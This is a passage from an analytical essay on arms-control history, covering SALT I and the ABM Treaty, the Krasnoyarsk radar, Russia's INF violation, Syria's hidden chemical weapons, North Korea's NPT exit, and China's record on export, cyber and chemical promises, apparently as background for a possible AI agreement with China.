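The SALT I talks are an earlier test. In 1969 the Soviet Union was rapidly adding long-range missiles and approaching parity with the United States. Richard Nixon wanted as many weapons programmes as possible under way before he negotiated. According to Cameron (2020) in *What History Can Teach*, Nixon hoped that funding a missile-defence system would give him enough leverage to stop the Soviet buildup.

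The proposed system, Safeguard, was to have a dozen sites across the United States. Its first phase survived the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Soviet leaders learned from the vote that Nixon would struggle to fund anything larger.

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had wanted Safeguard as a weapon, not a bargaining chip. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that he changed his position after the vote because, if Congress would pay for only two sites, a strict treaty could hold the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted the principle at once. Congress then seemed more willing to pay for sites, and the Pentagon regretted the offer. In 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued for most of a year before Nixon and his adviser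 Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed two sites each.

In return for limits on American missile defences, Moscow accepted a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. The freeze stopped the Soviet buildup but left the Soviet Union ahead, with 1,618 land-based launchers to just over 1,050. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about these terms, but he could not have got better ones because Congress opposed new weapons. Although the Senate had barely funded American missile defences, they still won a concession because they were what worried Moscow most. Holding out for a larger concession delayed the agreement by a year and gained nothing.

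### Arms control as competition

Laird did not think the ABM Treaty ended the contest. The treaty allowed research and some testing, and at the Pentagon's insistence it included a right to withdraw. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that the United States regularly used negotiations to compete, racing where it was technologically ahead and seeking treaties where the Soviet Union was strong.

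On this reading, each treaty applied the same rules to both countries but constrained the Soviet Union more. The ABM Treaty slowed a race that the United States could not yet afford and kept American laboratories working until it could. The INF Treaty banned missiles on land but not those on ships and aircraft, which favored the United States because it had the better navy and air force. START required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have.

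*The Purposes of Arms Control* suggests several reasons the disadvantaged side might sign anyway. It may misjudge the terms, or its leader may need a success at home. The two sides may have different expectations about the future. Or each may gain something different. In 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States, which promised in return not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

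Maurer's account fits a wider revision of Cold War history. Arms-control theorists held that treaties should keep both sides able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) observes that recent scholars of SALT think Washington's aims were far more competitive. But much of the evidence concerns what American officials hoped for. Some were defending treaties before a sceptical Congress and had reason to exaggerate the advantage, although Laird told Nixon much the same in private. Cameron also doubts that a technological edge meant much militarily when each country could destroy the other. He thinks its main value was reassuring allies, who might otherwise have built their own nuclear weapons.

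### New chemical weapons before the 1990 agreement

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and resumed in December 1987. The new artillery shells kept two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing, when they mixed to form nerve agent. Supporters of the programme argued that Moscow would negotiate seriously only if it faced a modern American stockpile. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to end production and cut each side's stocks to 5,000 tonnes. It never entered into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention superseded it.

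In April 1987, eight months before the United States resumed producing chemical weapons, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making them. The new American weapons came too late to influence that decision, though the prospect of them may have, since Congress had been arguing about funding them for years. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for negotiating from strength than it first appears.

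### When strength brought no deal

During the SALT I talks, the United States led in fitting a single missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These warheads should have been an excellent bargaining chip, but Washington kept them, and SALT I did not limit them. American planners expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads by the time the freeze on launchers expired in 1977. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird insisted that American promises to allies would not be credible without such improvements.

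The American advantage in multiple warheads did not last. The Soviet Union learned to build them too, and its larger missiles could carry more of them, which Maurer concedes offset the American improvements for a time. The next treaty, SALT II, then stalled in the Senate, where conservatives complained that it did not limit the size of Soviet missiles. Washington had traded away missile defence, which Congress would not fund, but kept multiple warheads, which Congress was willing to fund. That weakens the case for building weapons as bargaining chips.

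Strength can also provoke a rival to build more weapons. After what its leaders saw as a humiliation in the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union refused any agreement that would preserve American superiority in numbers, and it greatly expanded its missile force. It later sought strength by deploying the SS-20, and the United States responded by deploying missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat whom Burr quotes, wrote that the steps each side took for its own security looked threatening to the other.

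Ford's own speech describes a more recent failure. After Russia tested and built a missile that violated the INF Treaty, the first Trump administration began developing intermediate-range missiles to pressure Moscow, but Russia deployed its missile anyway.

Even with a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, the United States could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, because Stalin could end that monopoly by building his own bomb.

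### When strength helped

A threat must be credible to change a rival's choice. Soviet leaders could hope until late 1983 that protests would stop NATO's deployment, and Nixon's one-vote margin in the Senate weakened his bargaining position. Readiness to negotiate can make a threat more believable. According to Cameron, American officials thought any new missiles in Europe had to come with an offer of talks, to limit political controversy there. The offer to give up the missiles therefore helped allied governments accept them.

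The rival must also find the offer acceptable. Moscow immediately accepted equal numbers of missile-defence sites but refused a ratio of four to one. The zero option is a harder case, because Moscow eventually accepted its lopsided terms. By then the Soviet leadership saw its own interests differently, and American pressure was only one of the causes. A government that makes a one-sided offer may have to wait years for a rival leadership that wants it.

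Finally, the stronger side must be willing to give up its advantage. The United States destroyed every Pershing II, but it never offered to give up its multiple warheads in the same way and got no concessions for them.

This last condition is the hardest for Ford's proposal to meet. He argues that the United States needs a larger arsenal because it will soon face two major nuclear rivals. When the United States set the size of its present force in 2010, it had to deter perhaps 1,850 Russian and Chinese warheads, and he expects about 3,050 by 2035. If he is right, Washington could not give up the additional weapons in a deal with Russia alone, because it would still need them against China. His most likely bargaining chip is the sea-launched cruise missile, which the Pentagon said in 2018 it hoped would persuade Russia to negotiate. But Ford also calls the missile necessary for deterrence,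 and if Moscow believes him, it has little reason to expect the United States to give it up in a treaty.

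## What happened when states broke or left agreements

A government that signs an agreement willingly may still cheat on it or leave. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US government's arms-control agency, thought negotiators of his day worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would happen afterward. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains from cheating.

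Enforcing an agreement requires detecting a violation, proving it to people who have not seen the intelligence, and penalizing the violator. Western governments lacked solid evidence about Biopreparat for most of two decades. More often, they have detected a violation fairly early but struggled to prove it or penalize the violator.

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. The injured country can restore the balance that would have existed without a treaty by building the weapons it had given up. This is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. In the earlier worked example, this would make L zero, which was enough to destroy the deal. The injured country can also go further and leave the violator worse off than before. But that also hurts the punisher, who must pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé was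 pessimistic about whether governments would do it.

Violations had become harder to prove by 2001, according to Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The Reagan administration had failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many of them stopped trusting American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish violators. Violations also rarely threaten everyone equally. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

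### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. Such radars take years to build, so the rule was supposed to give each side long warning that the other was preparing a nationwide missile defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, so detection was slow even for a building ten storeys high. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

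Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) describes a book in which two former Soviet arms-control experts explain the choice of site for the radar. They say a legal site in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland. On this account, the radar was meant for early warning but was built at an illegal site. Twenty American senators argued in 1988, however, that its position near Soviet missile bases suggested it was meant to direct a missile defence.

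The cover story convinced few people. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including George Kennan and Robert McNamara, said publicly that the radar broke the treaty, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as something hardliners had made up. Soviet officials also knew that the radar was a violation. Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note in December 1986, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

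Washington had more trouble deciding on a penalty. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were split over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. That finding would have entitled the United States to suspend all or part of the treaty. Most of the experts thought the radar qualified, according to the White House paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. But five years after the satellite found the site, no agency had proposed a suspension and nobody had a military response ready. Opponents of the declaration warned that announcing a breach and then doing nothing might look weak.

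The one penalty the United States could impose without preparation was to withhold new treaties. In August 1988 it told Moscow that it could conclude neither START nor a treaty on space and missile defence while the radar stood, and that halting construction would not be enough, according to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988).

Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also proposed turning the site into a space research centre. But in September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian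 Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and the two countries signed START in 1991.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best example of a superpower correcting a violation under pressure, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The Soviets could not hide or move the radar, and an enemy could have destroyed it quickly in a war. Its builders had broken the treaty mainly to save money. Gorbachev wanted cuts in long-range missiles far more than he wanted the radar, and he was already making larger concessions elsewhere.

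### The missile Russia denied building

Russia's violation of the INF Treaty was much harder to prove. The treaty's ban on land-based missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, but each side could still test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it intended them for ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia used this exception. Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

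American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, but did not describe the missile or release evidence. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that the split test programme partly explains why the Obama administration published no conclusive evidence.

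Publishing more could also have exposed American sources. Coats said Russian officials kept asking for details to learn how the United States had detected the missile. Accusers therefore face a trade-off between transparency and security, as countries under inspection do.

Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then insisted that its range was legal. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty, if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia still displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, though this could not establish how far the missile could fly. NATO governments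 boycotted the display.

Better public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say that Russia fired the 9M729 twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025, and that one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres. More than six years after the treaty ended, independent experts examined photographs of the debris for Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* and thought it very likely came from the 9M729.

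The penalties were late and mild. Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016. A year later, the Trump administration announced economic measures against entities involved in making it and began research on an American equivalent, promising to stop both if Russia complied. According to *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy* (Reif, 2018), the aim was to bring Russia back into compliance and "deny it any military advantage". Denying Russia an advantage is only what Iklé called restoration.

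Allied governments accepted the need for a response but limited it. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said the alliance would not mirror Russia and did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. This was probably wise politics, given the protests of the 1980s, but it also meant that Russia did not have to expect another deployment like that of the Pershing II missiles in that decade.

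The United States formally left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It had a reasonable case for leaving, since staying would have meant observing a limit that Russia ignored. But withdrawal made little sense as a punishment. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, guesses that the Russian General Staff had always wanted to recover what Gorbachev gave away in 1987. If so, the United States gave the Russian military something it wanted and let Moscow share the blame with Washington. Krepon calls this speculative, but it is consistent with Russia's willingness to lose the treaty rather than the missile.

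### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because it feared American airstrikes. The United States had threatened them after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, and Russia joined it in pressing Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons. Syria declared weapons at 26 locations, AP (2026) reports, and handed over a large stockpile for destruction. This kept Assad from using those weapons, which condemnation alone would probably not have done.

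Assad kept some of Syria's chemical weapons. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it came to suspect about 100 further sites. It also found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons repeatedly, which Assad's government denied. Inspectors could tell that the declaration had gaps, but they did not know where the missing weapons were.

The 2013 threat was meant to make Assad join the convention, and he had joined. Making a new threat was harder, especially after Russia entered the war on his side in 2015. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, after another sarin attack, and struck again a year later with Britain and France. Both operations were brief. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's rights and privileges, a small penalty for a government ten years into a fight for survival.

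The full extent of the deception began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government has arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 munitions like those used in Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), an Arabic news report. The mission also listed ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, and said 18 people were under arrest.

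In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The search continues, and in early November a team found what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Inspectors have seen the weapons themselves, so the evidence does not depend only on the word of Syria's new rulers, who have good reason to expose their predecessor.

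Even so, not everyone has accepted the proof. When the Security Council discussed the finds in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994 it froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, partly credited sanctions for the North Korean decisions that Washington wanted. The system had worked reasonably well up to this point, because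 inspectors had caught a discrepancy and pressure had produced a deal.

The framework collapsed in 2002. In October the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. North Korea denied it, and complained that the promised reactors were years behind schedule. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day because it had already given the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

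The American decision to stop sending oil punished North Korea for a uranium programme that was probably years from producing a bomb, but it also ended the freeze on plutonium, which could produce one sooner. Supporters of the decision could say that sending more oil would have rewarded a government caught cheating. But Washington had no good way to stop North Korea from turning to plutonium, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Losing the oil hurt North Korea, but its leaders evidently valued the bomb more.

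### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

A state that openly leaves an agreement after giving the required notice breaks no rule, so the remaining members don't have to detect or prove a violation. They still have to decide how to respond, and critics of arms control argue that by then those members are already at a disadvantage.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, favoured the party willing to defect. In its account, when Japan withdrew and began building freely, the others had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

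The dates weaken the claim. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other members had two years to prepare. A limit also handicaps a country only if the country would otherwise have built more. For aircraft carriers, at least, budgets constrained the United States more than the treaty did. The treaty allowed it 135,000 tons of carriers, and a decade later it was still far below that figure. Congress did not authorise a navy up to the treaty limits until the Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934.

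Congress also kept the army small between the wars, though no treaty limited it. The treaty may still have made Congress complacent, as R Street could reply.

The argument is stronger for battleships, because the treaty did stop American construction. But it also stopped Japan's, and Japan had a much smaller economy to support a naval race. The United States laid down its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, about a week before Japan laid down the *Yamato*. R Street is right that design habits outlasted the rules, since the American ship followed a 35,000-ton limit and the Japanese one was nearly twice as heavy. That was a real disadvantage of complying, though a much smaller one than losing a naval race.

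### What made consequences credible

In 1988 the United States responded to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk by withholding a future treaty that the Soviet Union wanted. With North Korea in 2002 and with Russia over the INF Treaty in 2019, it instead ended its side of an existing agreement, which the other government valued less than the weapons. Cancelling an agreement punishes a government for cheating only if that government still values the agreement, and governments often cheat because they no longer do.

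A prepared response matters most when the violator has no such prize to gain. The White House paper of 1988 proposed that the Pentagon work out responses in enough detail for the president to order one "without further study", and that officials involve Congress from the start. The advice was sound but came five years after the discovery. In the case of the 9M729, Washington announced its research on a matching missile nine years after the first suspicions and a year after Russia had begun deployment. Moscow had little reason to think that stopping would spare it anything. An American programme ready to start in 2014 might have changed Moscow's calculation, although Ford's doubts about Russian interest in arms control give some reason to think it would not have.

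Allies can increase a penalty or cancel it out. The Soviet Union had no patron that could give it START if the United States refused, whereas Assad had Russia's backing and North Korea had China's. Allies that agree on the facts may also disagree on the response. NATO blamed Russia for the end of the INF Treaty but ruled out the deployment that Moscow would have feared most.

### When compliance brings no relief

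Punishment can also fail when a state expects to be punished whether or not it complies. Saddam Hussein had reason to expect this, since the United States kept trying to remove him after his weapons programmes had stopped.

The earlier worked example shows when this encourages cheating. There, keeping the limit is worth 3. Cheating with an even chance of being caught is also worth 3, which is half of the 10-point prize minus half of the 4-point penalty. If the state believes it has a one-in-four chance of suffering the penalty even when it complies, complying is worth only 1.25. If an undetected cheat faces the same one-in-four chance, cheating also falls to 1.25, and the two options are still equal. But if the weapon would protect its owner from that unprovoked punishment, cheating is still worth 3 and becomes the better choice. Nuclear weapons offer this kind of protection, so threats of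 regime change are especially likely to backfire against a state that could build them.

The punisher therefore has to be able to promise restraint as well as threaten harm, and the American record on this is mixed. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran during Trump's first term, although Russia and Iran were complying. Perkovich thinks that leaving the Iran deal brought Iran much closer to being able to build a bomb, and that many governments now doubt whether they can trust the United States as a partner.

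The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and later decided to tear it down. Shevardnadze defended that decision against complaints that he was forgetting Soviet interests, saying that Moscow was "saving the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The United States withdrew from the treaty less than 13 years later, though it did so legally.

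## China's record on dual-use promises

China took no part in the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. Its record consists mostly of promises to stop selling nuclear and missile technology and ingredients for chemical weapons, stealing foreign companies' trade secrets, and supplying the chemicals that criminals turn into fentanyl. Beijing usually made these promises to Washington during a dispute, and often just before a summit.

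China's dual-use promises are an easier test than an AI treaty would be. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention required China's armed forces to give up a weapon, and Beijing has never agreed to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. But companies handled much of the technology, as they do with AI, so keeping the promises depended on whether Beijing was able and willing to control its own firms.

### Nuclear and missile exports

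Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and the blueprint of a bomb China had already tested. By the 1990s the United States was trying to stop smaller Chinese transfers. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012), a history written for the US Congress, describes five promises China made in that decade.

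| Date | What China promised | What the United States offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To follow international guidelines on missile exports | An end to the sanctions of June 1991 | Complete M-11 missiles reached Pakistan |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles above a set range and payload | An end to the sanctions of August 1993 | Chinese help with a missile factory in Pakistan |
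| May 1996 | Not to assist nuclear sites that lacked international inspection | No sanctions over the sale of ring magnets | Some contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme continued |
| October 1997 | To start no new nuclear projects in Iran | Permission for American firms to sell China reactors | No large new projects, but Chinese firms went on supplying materials |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to pass export-control laws | No sanctions for past sales, and renewed satellite trade | More shipments in 2001, and the laws in August 2002 |

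Kan relies heavily on newspaper reports of leaked intelligence, so some of the transfers she lists are only alleged. American officials later confirmed several of the most important ones.

The voluntary missile guidelines of 1987 cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which China's M-11 can just do. In June 1991 the United States restricted exports of satellites and supercomputers to punish Chinese companies for sending M-11 technology to Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions in March 1992, after China tentatively promised to follow the guidelines. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, later told senators that China had delivered 34 complete missiles to Pakistan in November 1992.

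Washington imposed sanctions again in August 1993, but only for M-11 equipment. The Independent reported at the time that the sanctions could halt hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of trade. A finding that China had sold whole missiles would have required harsher penalties, and the State Department put off that finding for years. One explanation for the delay was that the missiles were still in their crates at a Pakistani air base. In September 1999 the intelligence agencies said publicly that Pakistan had the missiles, and five days later the State Department answered that it needed a "high standard of evidence". It made the finding in November 2000 and immediately waived the penalty in return for another promise from China.

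China's 1994 promise changed what it sold. Kan describes no later delivery of complete missiles to Pakistan. Instead, Chinese firms reportedly supplied blueprints, equipment and special steel that helped Pakistan make its own, which may have been worth more in the long run than the missiles themselves. The two governments had settled the question of finished weapons, but it was never clear whether China had also promised to stop dual-use exports like these. The guidelines come with an annex that lists controlled components. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said that China's commitment covered both the guidelines and the annex, but according to a 2000 Senate report, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines.

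The 1996 dispute over ring magnets concerned a sale worth only about $70,000. A subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold 5,000 of the magnets to Khan's laboratory, which could use them in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The sale apparently violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined in 1992. After the Washington Times published the story, American officials argued over who in Beijing had known. The CIA director and the defence secretary thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. The Commerce and Treasury departments saw no solid proof, and sanctions could have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse. China's leaders said they had not known about the sale, and Washington accepted a public promise instead of imposing sanctions.

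China's 1997 promise about Iran came closest to success. China had planned to sell Iran power reactors and a plant for converting uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich. Just before a summit in Washington, the Chinese foreign minister handed over a secret letter promising to start no new nuclear projects with Iran after finishing two small ones. In return, President Clinton put into effect a 1985 agreement that let American companies sell reactors to China. Three months later, American officials learned that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used to process uranium, with false papers about the buyer. The United States protested, and China reportedly stopped the sale.

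The prospect of American reactors was only part of the reason China pulled back, since it had dropped the large projects before it wrote the letter. Iran had trouble paying and had turned to Russia for a reactor. Israel, an important arms supplier to China, had also objected. Iran could still pursue the conversion plant after the contract ended, because China had already given it the blueprint. By February 2001 the CIA had stopped reporting that China appeared to be keeping its promise. Chinese companies later supplied Iran with special steel and, reportedly, with valves and gauges useful for enrichment.

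In the first months after the missile promise of November 2000, a Chinese company reportedly made 12 shipments of missile parts to Pakistan. The United States imposed sanctions in September 2001 that effectively ended the satellite trade it had just agreed to resume. China published its missile export law in August 2002, 21 months after promising it "as soon as possible" and two months before its leader, Jiang Zemin, visited President George W. Bush in Texas.

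The law gave Beijing the power to stop such sales, but Beijing did not always use it. In May 2003 the United States banned imports from NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, for selling missile technology to Iran after the law took effect. The ban covered trade worth more than $100 million a year. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, said in 2005 that the Chinese government had still done nothing to stop the company. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* counts 18 occasions between 2009 and the start of 2015 when the Obama administration sanctioned entities in China. The Bush administration had done so 20 times. Those totals reflect American enforcement as well as Chinese conduct, and they include repeated penalties on the same few traders.

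### Chemicals and the *Yinhe*

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. China also issued rules on chemical exports between 1993 and 1998. The pressure was less direct than in the missile cases. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so China, with its large chemical industry, had a commercial reason to join.

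A few months after China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States accused it of shipping two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran on the *Yinhe*, a container ship that left China in July 1993. In *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), John Tkacik, who was the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau in 1993, recalled that he and his colleagues considered the intelligence "solid gold", though someone asked whether China was setting them up.

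Without mentioning a ship, American officials first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether selling one of the chemicals abroad would be legal, and learned that it would not be. They made their accusation only after the *Yinhe* had left Chinese waters, because the CIA feared that China would otherwise get rid of the evidence. China denied the charge and made the dispute public in early August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American warships and aircraft followed the ship while diplomats looked for a Gulf country that would let it dock for a search.

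China eventually agreed to a joint inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. Inspectors then searched the rest of the cargo, about 600 containers, and found neither chemical. The State Department admitted this in September but did not apologise. China's state shipping line demanded $12.93 million in damages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*.

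Some American officials continued to insist that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had unloaded them or thrown them into the sea. The shipping line called this impossible. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, offered another explanation. According to Stanford University News Service, he said his sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had blocked them. He also said Beijing had learned of the shipment by intercepting an American intelligence report. Hua's evidence is second-hand, and Tkacik never learned whether the cause was deception or bad luck. But if Hua was right, China had enforced its own rules, and a private warning in July would have spared Washington the embarrassment.

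The search cleared the *Yinhe*, and for years China used the case to dismiss other accusations. Tkacik recalled that Chinese officials cited it whenever the Americans claimed to have intelligence about a sale. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* suggested that American officials might now hesitate to confront China without conclusive proof, even though they were tracking new sales. The officials usually lost track of the chemicals once a ship reached the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas.

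Later American findings were less dramatic and probably more reliable. In May 1997, a month after China ratified the convention, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, five Chinese citizens and a Hong Kong company for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. It said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. In July 2002 it penalised eight Chinese companies and individuals, some for a second time, over transfers made between September 2000 and October 2001.

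In some of these cases, it is unclear whether China broke a promise. Many of the goods, such as corrosion-resistant equipment lined with glass, were on a list kept by the Australia Group, an association of exporting countries that China had not joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention does forbid its members to help anyone make chemical weapons, whatever goods are involved. But whether selling a glass-lined tank breaks that rule depends on what the buyer intends to do with it, and American officials rarely published what they knew about buyers' intentions.

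### Commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so each country could still hack the other for defence plans. It had no inspectors and no agreed way of deciding whether a theft was for commercial gain or ordinary espionage.

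The United States had been increasing pressure on China over hacking for more than a year. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, the first time it had brought such a case against another government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions for hacking. By September newspapers were reporting that he was about to use that power against Chinese companies, and a week before Xi arrived in Washington, Obama said publicly that he was preparing measures.

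Private security companies provided most of the public evidence about what happened next. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit networks in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Advisers to the American government and security executives told Reuters in June 2016 that China appeared to be keeping its word.

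FireEye gave the agreement little credit because the decline had started more than a year earlier. It credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and the American charges and threats. But its own figures suggest the agreement may have mattered more than FireEye allowed. The monthly count fell by a little over 40% in the 15 months before July 2015, and by almost 90% in the following ten months. Some of the later drop came just before Xi's visit, when Beijing had strong reason to avoid a scandal. The threat of sanctions and the agreement that removed it came so close together that monthly counts can't separate their effects.

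A fall in detected break-ins could also mean that the hackers had become harder to detect. FireEye could see only what happened to its customers and the companies that called it in. The fall is more believable because a security company has no commercial reason to announce that hacking is declining. But 13 of the groups still broke into American, European or Japanese companies after the agreement. Several of these cases were ambiguous. For example, one group had packaged files on navigation software, which could be useful to an airline supplier or a missile designer. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage and had not given it up.

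By 2018 American officials said that China had broken the agreement. The US Trade Representative reported in March that Chinese theft through computer networks was continuing, and a senior National Security Agency official said in November that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two men it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, accusing them of a campaign to hack companies through the firms that managed their computer systems. China denied the charges.

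The accusations came during a trade war, when Washington had a reason to publicise Chinese misconduct, but they gave names, dates and methods and were more specific than most of the claims about missile sales. According to the indictment, the campaign against computer-service firms began around 2014, just as private analysts were detecting fewer break-ins. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have been a shift from army hackers who were easy to detect to more careful ones in the intelligence service. The agreement probably reduced the theft for a time, but by less than the drop in detected break-ins implies.

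### Fentanyl and its ingredients

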